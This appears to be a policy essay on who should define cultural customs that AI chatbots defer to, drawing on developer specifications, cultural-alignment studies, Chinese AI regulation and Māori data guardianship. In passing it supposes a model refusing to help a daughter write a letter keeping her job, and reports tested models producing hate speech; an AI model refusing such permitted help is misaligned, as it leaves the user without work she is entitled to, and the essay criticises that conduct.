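Sanctions also partly reflect who has power. A daughter's relatives may gossip about her when she moves away, but not about her brother when he does. A system that learns from approval and disapproval may then learn to hold her to the custom even if she disapproves of it, because her relatives outnumber her.

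The description of the opposing view is also open to question. Its main example is a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, that AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. In the version Leibo and colleagues quote, the proposal applies where those wishes converge, so it does not require that they always converge. Leibo and colleagues could fairly reply that somebody has to judge where wishes converge, and would do so from inside one culture, but the same objection applies to whoever writes their guardrails.

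Their practical advice doesn't depend on the whole theory, because a community could reasonably adjust the manners of the AI system it uses even if some moral principles hold everywhere.

### What developers have written

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override the root rules in a conversation, but businesses and users can change many of the defaults below them. On moral questions, the model should by default present relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side. But it should clearly state that violations of fundamental human rights, such as genocide and slavery, are wrong.

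One example concerns the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. In the approved answer, the model explains why communities value these councils and mentions that some rulings conflict with national law or human rights standards. In the disapproved answer, it says that modern courts should probably replace them. OpenAI asks the model to describe the councils fairly but does not tell it to follow their rulings. The company has since revised the document, but its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to this rule in the updates of December 2025 and August 2026.

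OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says locally relevant AI should reflect cultural norms and values, and the company is trying out a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum. But in its consumer products, OpenAI lets localization affect language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. Under this policy, users in Tallinn and Riyadh who ask ChatGPT whether daughters should inherit equally ought to get the same facts, weighed the same way.

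The difficult cases are those where people disagree about whether a practice is a cultural perspective or a violation of rights. The nephew in Fujian would call the exclusion of daughters from inheritance a cultural perspective, while many lawyers would call it a violation of rights. Genocide and slavery are too extreme to help classify this practice.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models on 21 January 2026. The document's primary audience is Claude, according to Mor, Abend and colleagues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. The constitution asks Claude to default strongly to conventional, expected behaviour, and to treat a serious conflict with widely shared values as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong.

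This is close to Burke's warning that each person's private stock of reason is small. But Anthropic has in mind norms that most people share, such as the rejection of murder, lying and exploitation. They are not the inheritance of any particular nation, so in Jiang's terms they belong more to heaven than to earth.

An essay in Lawfare quotes an instruction in Claude's constitution to preserve "functioning societal structures, democratic institutions, and human oversight mechanisms". A chamber of Confucian scholars with a veto would fit awkwardly into that list. The essay calls the constitution aggressively "WEIRD" (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic) because its core values include privacy, self-determination and individual wellbeing.

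The criticism has some force, because a model that tells a daughter the decision is hers already rejects the view that it belongs to her family. But this default leaves her more options than one that put the family first, since she can either follow her family's wishes or refuse.

### What models do by default

Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always match the constitution, so developers' intentions are only part of the evidence about how models behave. Early studies, including one by Tao and colleagues in 2024, found that models' answers often resembled opinions in the United States and other English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) reports that models had trouble with scenarios set in African-Islamic and Orthodox European countries. Building models locally may not solve the problem. *Fluent but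 Foreign* (2025) argues that even regional models, which developers promote as suited to local cultures, can be fluent in the language without sharing local values.

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling a model where the user comes from helps. The researchers asked four models 101 questions based on the World Values Survey, in thirteen combinations of language and country. They asked each question in the local language alone, then with a note that the user came from the country, then with an instruction to answer as a person from there, and then with a request to predict how such a person would answer.

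For each version, they measured how much closer the model came to the survey respondents' answers than it had when asked the plain question in English. The distances run from 0 to 1, and a negative figure means the model moved further away.

| Model | Local language only | User's country | Role-play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
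| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The prediction column roughly measures the information a model has about a country, and the user's-country column comes closer to measuring what guides its answers. Without a country named, GPT-5.4's answers were an average distance of 0.343 from local opinion. Naming the user's country shifted them by 0.166 on average but brought them only 0.007 closer, because shifts towards local opinion and away from it nearly cancelled out. The improvement was ten times as large when the model had to predict local opinion. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers were about equally close to local opinion in all three versions that named the country.

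Using the local language without naming a country moved three of the four models slightly away from local opinion. This is a reason not to guess a user's values from the language she writes in.

Some distance in these figures is unavoidable, because a single answer can't match a divided population. Surveys also record what people think now, which may differ from what custom expects of them. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether a model should move towards local opinion. The gains were concentrated on matters such as religion, gender roles and work, while questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult. Deference on gender roles could seriously harm a user.

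Models also tend to be out of date. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, compared four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with surveys of 40 countries from about 1999 to 2023. They used answers on ten standard indicators, such as national pride and the qualities people want in children, to place each country on two scales. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with physical and economic security to concern with tolerance and self-expression. They asked the models to estimate how a country's people would divide over each question, sometimes for a stated year and sometimes without one. They repeated every request ten times and averaged the results.

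The models generally placed countries near their latest surveyed position, but with a lag of several years. They showed only part of the change that had occurred, added movement in countries that had barely changed, and rarely reproduced a reversal. The finding about reversals rests on few cases, since only seven of the 40 countries were candidates for one. Still, a model that deferred to a society's practices would often be deferring to an older version of them. If China turned back towards Confucian values, as Jiang hopes, a model with this weakness might still describe the country as becoming steadily more secular.

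Developers can also train a model for one culture. *CAReDiO* (2025) compares an ordinary Llama model with versions trained for particular countries. The ordinary model's answers were usually general and sometimes had a Western slant. The Singaporean version emphasised respect for elders and social harmony, and the Chinese one emphasised Confucian ethics and "face". The paper presents these differences as an improvement.

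Jiang might agree, but a Chinese liberal or a Uyghur could reasonably call it a stereotype. *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) argues more generally that developers who work from checklists of cultural data reduce cultures to static stereotypes. A model tuned in this way may obscure the differences among Chinese people, even if it captures differences between China and America that an untuned model may miss.

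### A daughter's question

Zhou Ting is a 41-year-old accountant in Chengdu whose brother lives in Shenzhen. Their father has had a stroke. She tells a chatbot that her family expects her, as a good daughter, to quit her job and look after him, and asks whether she must.

The model's answer should reflect that her family's version of the custom is not the oldest one. The traditional rule gave the duty to sons, and in practice to their wives, while a married daughter owed care to her husband's parents. The answer should also reflect Chinese law, which makes both sons and daughters responsible for supporting their parents. The law does not require her to resign. Children who can't provide the care themselves may arrange for another person or a nursing home to do it, in line with the parent's wishes.

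To describe the custom fairly, the model has to explain why her family cares about it. Many Chinese people see care at home as repayment for their upbringing, and some regard a nursing home as abandonment. Others think a child who pays for good care and visits often has done her duty. A fair answer would include both views and the salary and pension she would lose by resigning. It would be unfair to call her family backward, or to tell her that Chinese culture demands the sacrifice when Chinese families disagree about it.

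Deciding whether to follow the custom is harder. Zhou Ting has asked whether she must, so she has not accepted the custom, and a model that started planning her resignation would leave her question unanswered. There is no good reason to assume she shares her family's view, and if she resigned because of a wrong guess, she might never get a comparable job again. The model can still follow custom in smaller things, such as by assuming that she wants her father well looked after, or by suggesting that she talk to him before settling anything with her brother.

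In a comparable example from OpenAI, a user asks whether to break up with a partner. In the approved reply, the model tells the user that only they can decide, then asks a question to help them think. Zhou Ting needs more than that, because part of her question has a factual answer. If the model left out the law to stay neutral, she might go on believing that she had no choice.

It also helps to imagine that her brother had asked. One of the root rules in OpenAI's document prohibits models from discriminating by protected traits when they help people make decisions, unless law or context requires it. If the model would advise the brother to hire a carer, it should not advise her to resign. The custom itself should not count as context that requires different treatment, because then the rule would never protect anyone from a discriminatory custom.

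Suppose she decides to keep her job and wants help with a letter to her family. A model that upheld the custom would refuse, or would write a letter so apologetic that it encouraged them to try again. Jiang's grounds don't justify this. The identity and the duty at stake are hers. The experience behind the custom comes largely from families with several children and wives without salaries, and her staying at work doesn't threaten the survival of Chinese society. The model may well ask who will be with her father during the day, because he has had a stroke. That would be a reason to ask even in a country with no such custom.

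If she decides to resign instead, the model should help her write to her employer just as readily. Lecturing her on financial independence would also replace her values with someone else's.

The answer could change if the organisation deploying the model had given it different instructions. For example, a county government might use the model in an app for older people and tell it to encourage care at home. Under OpenAI's rules, the county could override the model's neutral stance on moral questions but not the rule on fairness. So the app could urge Zhou Ting and her brother to share the work, but it could not tell only her to resign.

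## Who may say what those practices are when AI defaults are set?

The chatbot that Zhou Ting consulted needs an account of what Chinese families expect of a daughter. That account could come from the government, an organisation that represents the people concerned, a survey, or the chatbot's developer. The four tests from the Lin family's dispute (descent, learning, living practice and authorisation) apply to these sources too. Authorisation matters most, because a default affects many people who had no part in setting it.

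### What China's rules ask for

China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "socialist core values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, equality and friendliness but not filial piety. The article also requires them to prevent discrimination based on ethnicity, belief, region and sex, and it does not mention tradition.

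China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, later proposed including traditional culture in AI training data. Its draft rules, published on 27 December 2025, cover AI services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users, such as companion apps. Article 10 would require providers to train on datasets that are, in the English wording of Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, "consistent with socialist core values and reflect excellent traditional Chinese culture."

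Geopolitechs thought companies would find it very hard to turn this into practical compliance measures. A compliance officer can check whether a dataset contains the *Analects*, but checking whether the whole dataset reflects traditional culture is much harder. The word "excellent" adds another problem, because someone has to decide which traditions are excellent. Foot-binding would obviously be excluded, but the custom that lets a nephew inherit a house ahead of a daughter is a less obvious case.

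The final rules, which five agencies issued on 10 April 2026 and which took effect on 15 July, dropped the clause. Perhaps the regulators decided that nobody could comply with the original wording. Article 11 now requires training data to have lawful sources and to conform to the law and socialist core values. It doesn't mention traditional culture, so a companion app need not cover Confucius. The rules do ban content that promotes "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own, so the app may not contradict the official history of the revolution.

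These rules exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants and education, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). A chatbot that only answered Zhou Ting's question would probably fall outside them, though the 2023 measures would still apply.

A government does well on learning because it can employ historians. It does less well on living practice, since the five agencies deal with the internet, economic planning, industry, policing and market regulation, and none of them maintains a practice such as keeping a family altar. On authorisation, the regulator gave the public about a month to comment on the draft by email or post. Most people get less say than that over a chatbot's defaults, but the public did not choose the officials who read the comments and cannot replace them.

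A state can make law without speaking for a tradition. It can forbid AI systems to help arrange child marriages because such marriages harm children, whether or not custom permits them. It needs standing to speak for the tradition only when it tells companies what the custom is.

This distinction matters most for China's 55 recognised minorities. On 12 March 2026 the legislature adopted the Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's New Ethnic Unity Law* (2026) describes as a turn from ethnic autonomy to enforced assimilation. The two earlier drafts, set beside the final text in Wei (2026), *Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress*, begin with a history in which all of China's peoples together created one splendid Chinese culture. The first draft also told the authorities to "promote the transformation of customs and habits" in marriage,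 according to Human Rights Watch's *China Draft Ethnic Unity Law Tightens Ideological Control* (2025). The same article would have barred anyone from obstructing a marriage on ethnic or religious grounds, which could have helped some couples, but a government that is trying to change a people's customs is an unreliable source on what those customs are.

The law also gives AI a role. In *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, Lopez and Ottinger (2026) note that Article 31 names the technology and includes a duty to delete and report content, and that Article 15 promotes the digitisation of minority languages. They argue that the state is building data in these languages so that AI can understand them well enough to police them. Little of this progress has reached commercial models. The ones Lopez tested still wrote hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian, so they failed both the speakers of those languages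 and the censors.

One government's account of a culture can also reach people in other countries, because many of the best models that anyone can download are Chinese. A congressional report named Airbnb and DoorDash among the American companies using these models (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, November 2026). However, Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models and found that some Chinese ones criticised their government. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, answered yes when asked whether China violates human rights.

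Ozerov's questions, however, were about politics. A model could criticise Beijing's human rights record and still have learned about Mongolian weddings from officially acceptable texts. Cowhig (2026), in *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure*, discusses a curated collection of Chinese training text meant to serve ideological purposes as well as improve models' Chinese. An American company that downloads a model to write software or answer customers has little reason to check what the model has learned about weddings.

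### Guardians of a language

In the far north of New Zealand, the speakers' own tribes control the data. Te Hiku Media, a radio station in Kaitaia owned by five *iwi* (tribes), has broadcast in Māori since 1990 and has used its archive of native speakers to build software that transcribes Māori speech. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (Te Hiku Media, 2022) describes the station as the guardian of these recordings, not their owner. Its licence requires any benefit from the data to go to the people the data came from. Te Hiku does not release the data openly, because a large company could then train on the recordings and sell the result. It handles requests for access according to *tikanga*, Māori custom.

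The arrangement affects what the software does. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, describe a new version of Te Hiku's transcription model that made fewer errors overall but had stopped recognising the local accent. People in the Far North often pronounce *wh* as *h*, so they say "hakarongo" for *whakarongo*, "to listen", although they spell it the usual way. Earlier versions handled this pronunciation, but the new one transcribed *whakamua*, "forward", as "haka mua", which makes no sense.

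The team suspected that the cause was 930 hours of English recordings it had added to the training data, in which the sound *h* is nearly always written with an *h*. Te Hiku's language specialists treated the fault as a reason not to release the model, even though the average score had improved. The engineers added about 90 hours of recordings with more regional variety and over 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between languages. This fixed the problem and lowered the overall error rate further. A company that looked only at the average would probably have released the faulty version, which worked badly for the speakers whose archive had made the model possible.

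Te Hiku has a good claim on all four tests. The five tribes own it, its language specialists know the recordings very well, and the recordings are of people speaking the language. Trustees represent the tribes. In May 2013, a meeting of elders and other native speakers passed two resolutions that set the direction of the station's digital work.

Authorisation is still the least certain of the four. By Te Hiku's figures, 84 percent of the tribes' members live outside the Far North, and many of them would have found it hard to attend a meeting there on a Thursday. Elders who grew up speaking the language are the right people to judge how a word should sound, but it is less clear that they can decide for a grandson in Auckland who wants to put his grandmother's recordings in an open dataset. The licence doesn't specify how such members would change its terms, only that "it will evolve as we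 see fit."

But Te Hiku also needs less authority than a government does, because it controls recordings and the tools made from them and does not tell anyone in Auckland how to speak.

A similar question came up at the University of Waikato, where a master's student, Kingsley Eng, built a synthetic voice in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect (University of Waikato, *A voice for the future*, 2025). Eng's supervisor, Te Taka Keegan, argues that a single standard form of Māori loses much of the language's richness (Te Ao Māori News, *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led sovereign AI*, 2026). A standard voice would also be a default, and it would favour some families' speech over others'. Keegan has not released the voice publicly and is discussing it with three iwi, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa. He says that guardianship should lie with them "rather than the university" (Telkom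 University, *Maori Text to Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values*, 2026). He does not think the university's expertise in making the voice entitles it to decide how people use the voice.

The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, apply the same idea to Indigenous peoples everywhere. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The principles supplement the earlier FAIR principles, which guide researchers in making data easy to find and reuse but do not address who should control it or benefit from it. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples likewise gives these peoples a right to control their cultural heritage.

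A people cannot sign a licence, though, so some person or body has to act for it. The CARE principles set no procedure for choosing that representative, for good reason, because outsiders who prescribed one would be helping to decide who spoke for each people. But a developer who wants to respect the principles may still have to choose between two bodies that both claim to represent the same tribe.

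### Survey answers as targets

Most societies have nothing like Te Hiku, so a developer may instead use opinion surveys to bring its model's answers closer to those of a country's people. Surveys have advantages over consulting elders and officials, because they include women, young people and dissenters and can show that a custom is dying out.

The weakness of surveys is that nobody has authorised the respondents to speak for others. A woman in Chengdu who answers a survey is speaking for herself. She may be statistically representative of a hundred thousand people, but they did not choose her, and she did not know that a company might use her answer to advise them.

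National averages also hide minorities. Suppose 70 percent of a country's people follow a certain mourning custom and 30 percent reject it. A model that assumes everyone follows it will be wrong for three users in ten. The minority may also be concentrated in one place, as in this invented group of 900 users:

| Region | Follow the custom | Reject it |
|---|---|---|
| North | 540 | 60 |
| South | 90 | 210 |
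| Whole country | 630 | 270 |

A single national default is wrong for 270 people, most of them in the south, where only a minority follow the custom. If the default assumes the custom only in the north, it is wrong for 60 northerners and 90 southerners, or one user in six. This is a clear improvement, but it requires knowing where each user comes from, and the model will misjudge southerners who have moved north. Asking users could prevent most of these errors.

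Measuring whether a model matches a culture is also difficult. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave 180 survey questions to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They varied the format without changing the meaning, by reversing the order of the four possible answers or by asking for an answer's full wording instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, with neighbouring answers a third of a point apart, people's answers varied among 15 countries with a standard deviation of 0.114. The changes of format often had a larger effect than that. A researcher might therefore find that a model resembled one country, reverse the order of the answers, and find that it resembled another.

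Two other results from the same research are just as awkward for developers. A model that resembled a culture on some questions did not reliably resemble it on others, so a short test could not replace a long one. When the researchers told models to take a particular country's perspective, the answers were erratic and unlike those of real people, even with prompts optimised for the purpose.

Khan and colleagues also revisited an earlier experiment that made models choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States and saving ten in Nigeria. Its main findings did not hold up once the models could answer that they had no preference. Some of the values researchers attribute to models may therefore result from forcing them to choose.

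These models are now old, and newer ones may be steadier. But Wedgwood and colleagues found only small improvements in more recent models, so a developer should check that those improvements hold when the format changes before building a default on them.

*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that the models it examined gave similar answers for every country, close to the middle of nearly every scale. Even a model with no information about a country will therefore seem to serve it well if the people there hold middling views.

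### Panels

Panels can provide more information than surveys because their members can react to what a model writes. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons that people in the United States, Brazil, France, India and Italy made between possible replies. It also reported a study of 15,000 people in five countries, whose preferences varied far more than the replies of 21 models did.

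This similarity among models undermines the usual way of training them, in which people pick the reply they prefer from several and the developer trains the model on their choices. If every reply tells Zhou Ting that the decision is hers alone, a person who thinks families should decide such things together cannot pick a reply that reflects that view. The researchers therefore prompted the model for replies that reflected different values. They treat the ability to represent diverse preferences as an intermediate step, and do not conclude that a model should follow every preference it can learn. People in only five countries contributed to the dataset, and none were in China or Africa.

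Anthropic tried a different kind of panel in 2023. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, it invited about a thousand Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. Software divided the voters into two groups by how they voted, and the organisers favoured statements that had support in both. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the resulting constitution, about half of which overlapped with the company's own.

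The participants knew what they were voting on, which gives this panel better authorisation than a survey. But a thousand Americans cannot speak for people in Chengdu. The panel's method also suits general principles better than inherited customs. Most people in both groups can agree that a chatbot should be honest, but a rule about ancestral rites may matter greatly to a few participants and not at all to the rest. A procedure that looks for agreement across groups will tend to leave out such a rule.

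### The developer's choice

Developers decide what the practices are whenever nobody else does. Even when they appear to leave the decision to others, they choose whom or what to rely on. A company that uses a values survey has chosen that survey, including its questions and its use of national averages. If the company instead consults the senior man of the Lin lineage, it has chosen his account over Lin Mei's.

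By the four tests, a developer is a weak spokesman for almost any tradition. Its staff may include people who grew up with a custom, but the company did not hire them to represent anyone. Its customers authorise it to provide a service, and they usually choose a chatbot for its abilities or price, without knowing what assumptions about their families are built into it.

A developer can claim that its models are learned, since they are trained on more text about Chinese ritual than any scholar has read, but that text favours the great tradition over the little one. Some languages have little written text at all. Leoni and colleagues note that nobody wrote Māori until the early 1800s, and that later attempts to replace it with English further limited the supply of text. Much of what Te Hiku knows about the Far North's speech comes from radio interviews, which would be missing from training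 data drawn from public web pages. In China, officials, scholars and the compilers of genealogies left most of the records of family custom. They were nearly all men, and they seldom recorded what daughters thought of the rules. A developer that relies on its training data to settle what the practices are therefore gives extra standing to the people who did the writing.

### A council of tradition-bearers

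A developer could consult a standing council of people who keep up a society's customs, study them, or have reason to object to them. Jiang's House of the Nation is an obvious model, but a close copy would share at least three of its faults.

The company would take the Duke's place and choose all the members. It would probably pay them too, and they would soon learn which kinds of advice led to another invitation. Outside bodies could choose some members instead, as Bell suggests for the religious seats in Jiang's chamber, but the company would still decide which bodies to ask.

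Fixed categories would become outdated as customs changed. A list of Chinese tradition-bearers drawn up in 1980 would probably have included monks, historians and lineage elders. It would probably have left out daughters without siblings who perform the rites for their parents, because there were few of them before the one-child policy. A council should therefore review its categories every few years and let people outside it propose new ones.

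Jiang's plan also has no known way of removing an ordinary member. On a company's council, a member who had lost the community's confidence could keep speaking for it for years. The obvious solution is to let whoever chose a member also recall them. The company should not have this power, because it could then remove anyone who criticised it.

All these faults would do less harm if the council's power were only advisory. Suppose a council of twelve considers whether a model that helps plan funerals in Fujian should assume that a male relative leads the mourners. Eight members say yes, and four say that many families now choose a daughter. If the vote is binding, the minority's view has no effect, and the model will suggest Lin Mei's cousin for her father's funeral. If the council only advises, the developer can use both opinions and have the model explain that families differ, then ask who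 will lead.

If the council only advises, the company can ignore it. Publishing the advice, the dissent and the company's reply would make ignoring the council more embarrassing but would not prevent it. But binding power would be worse, because the council would then set defaults for millions of people who had not chosen it.

Rotating council members would stop a few people from speaking for a tradition permanently. It helps only if someone other than the company chooses the replacements, because short terms would otherwise make members more dependent on the company. Rotation may also push out people with rare knowledge, such as the last elders who speak a dialect from childhood. They could still give evidence to the council after their terms, but without a vote.

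Some seats should go to people who grew up with a custom and have rejected it, or whom it has disadvantaged. A company that picked its own dissenters would be tempted to pick polite ones, so a lottery among volunteers would be better. These members would often lose the vote, but they would make it harder for the others to tell a developer that everyone in their society agrees.

None of this would work on a large scale. Wang needed fourteen categories to list the members of Jiang's chamber for one country, and a chatbot may serve people from thousands of communities. A developer might manage a dozen councils for societies where it has many users and customs are seriously disputed. Elsewhere, its model would have to rely on what users say about themselves.

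So users need a right to opt out whether or not their society has a council. Zhou Ting should be able to tell a chatbot once that she does not want advice based on her family's customs, and it should remember this. She is unlikely to use this right unless she knows the default exists, so the model should mention a custom when it relies on one for anything important.

Letting users opt out protects them but not the other people their decisions affect. Lin Mei can turn off the custom on her own phone, but her cousin can leave it on when he asks for help with a letter claiming her father's house. In that case, inheritance law and the developer's rules against discrimination have to protect her, and the council should have no power to weaken either.
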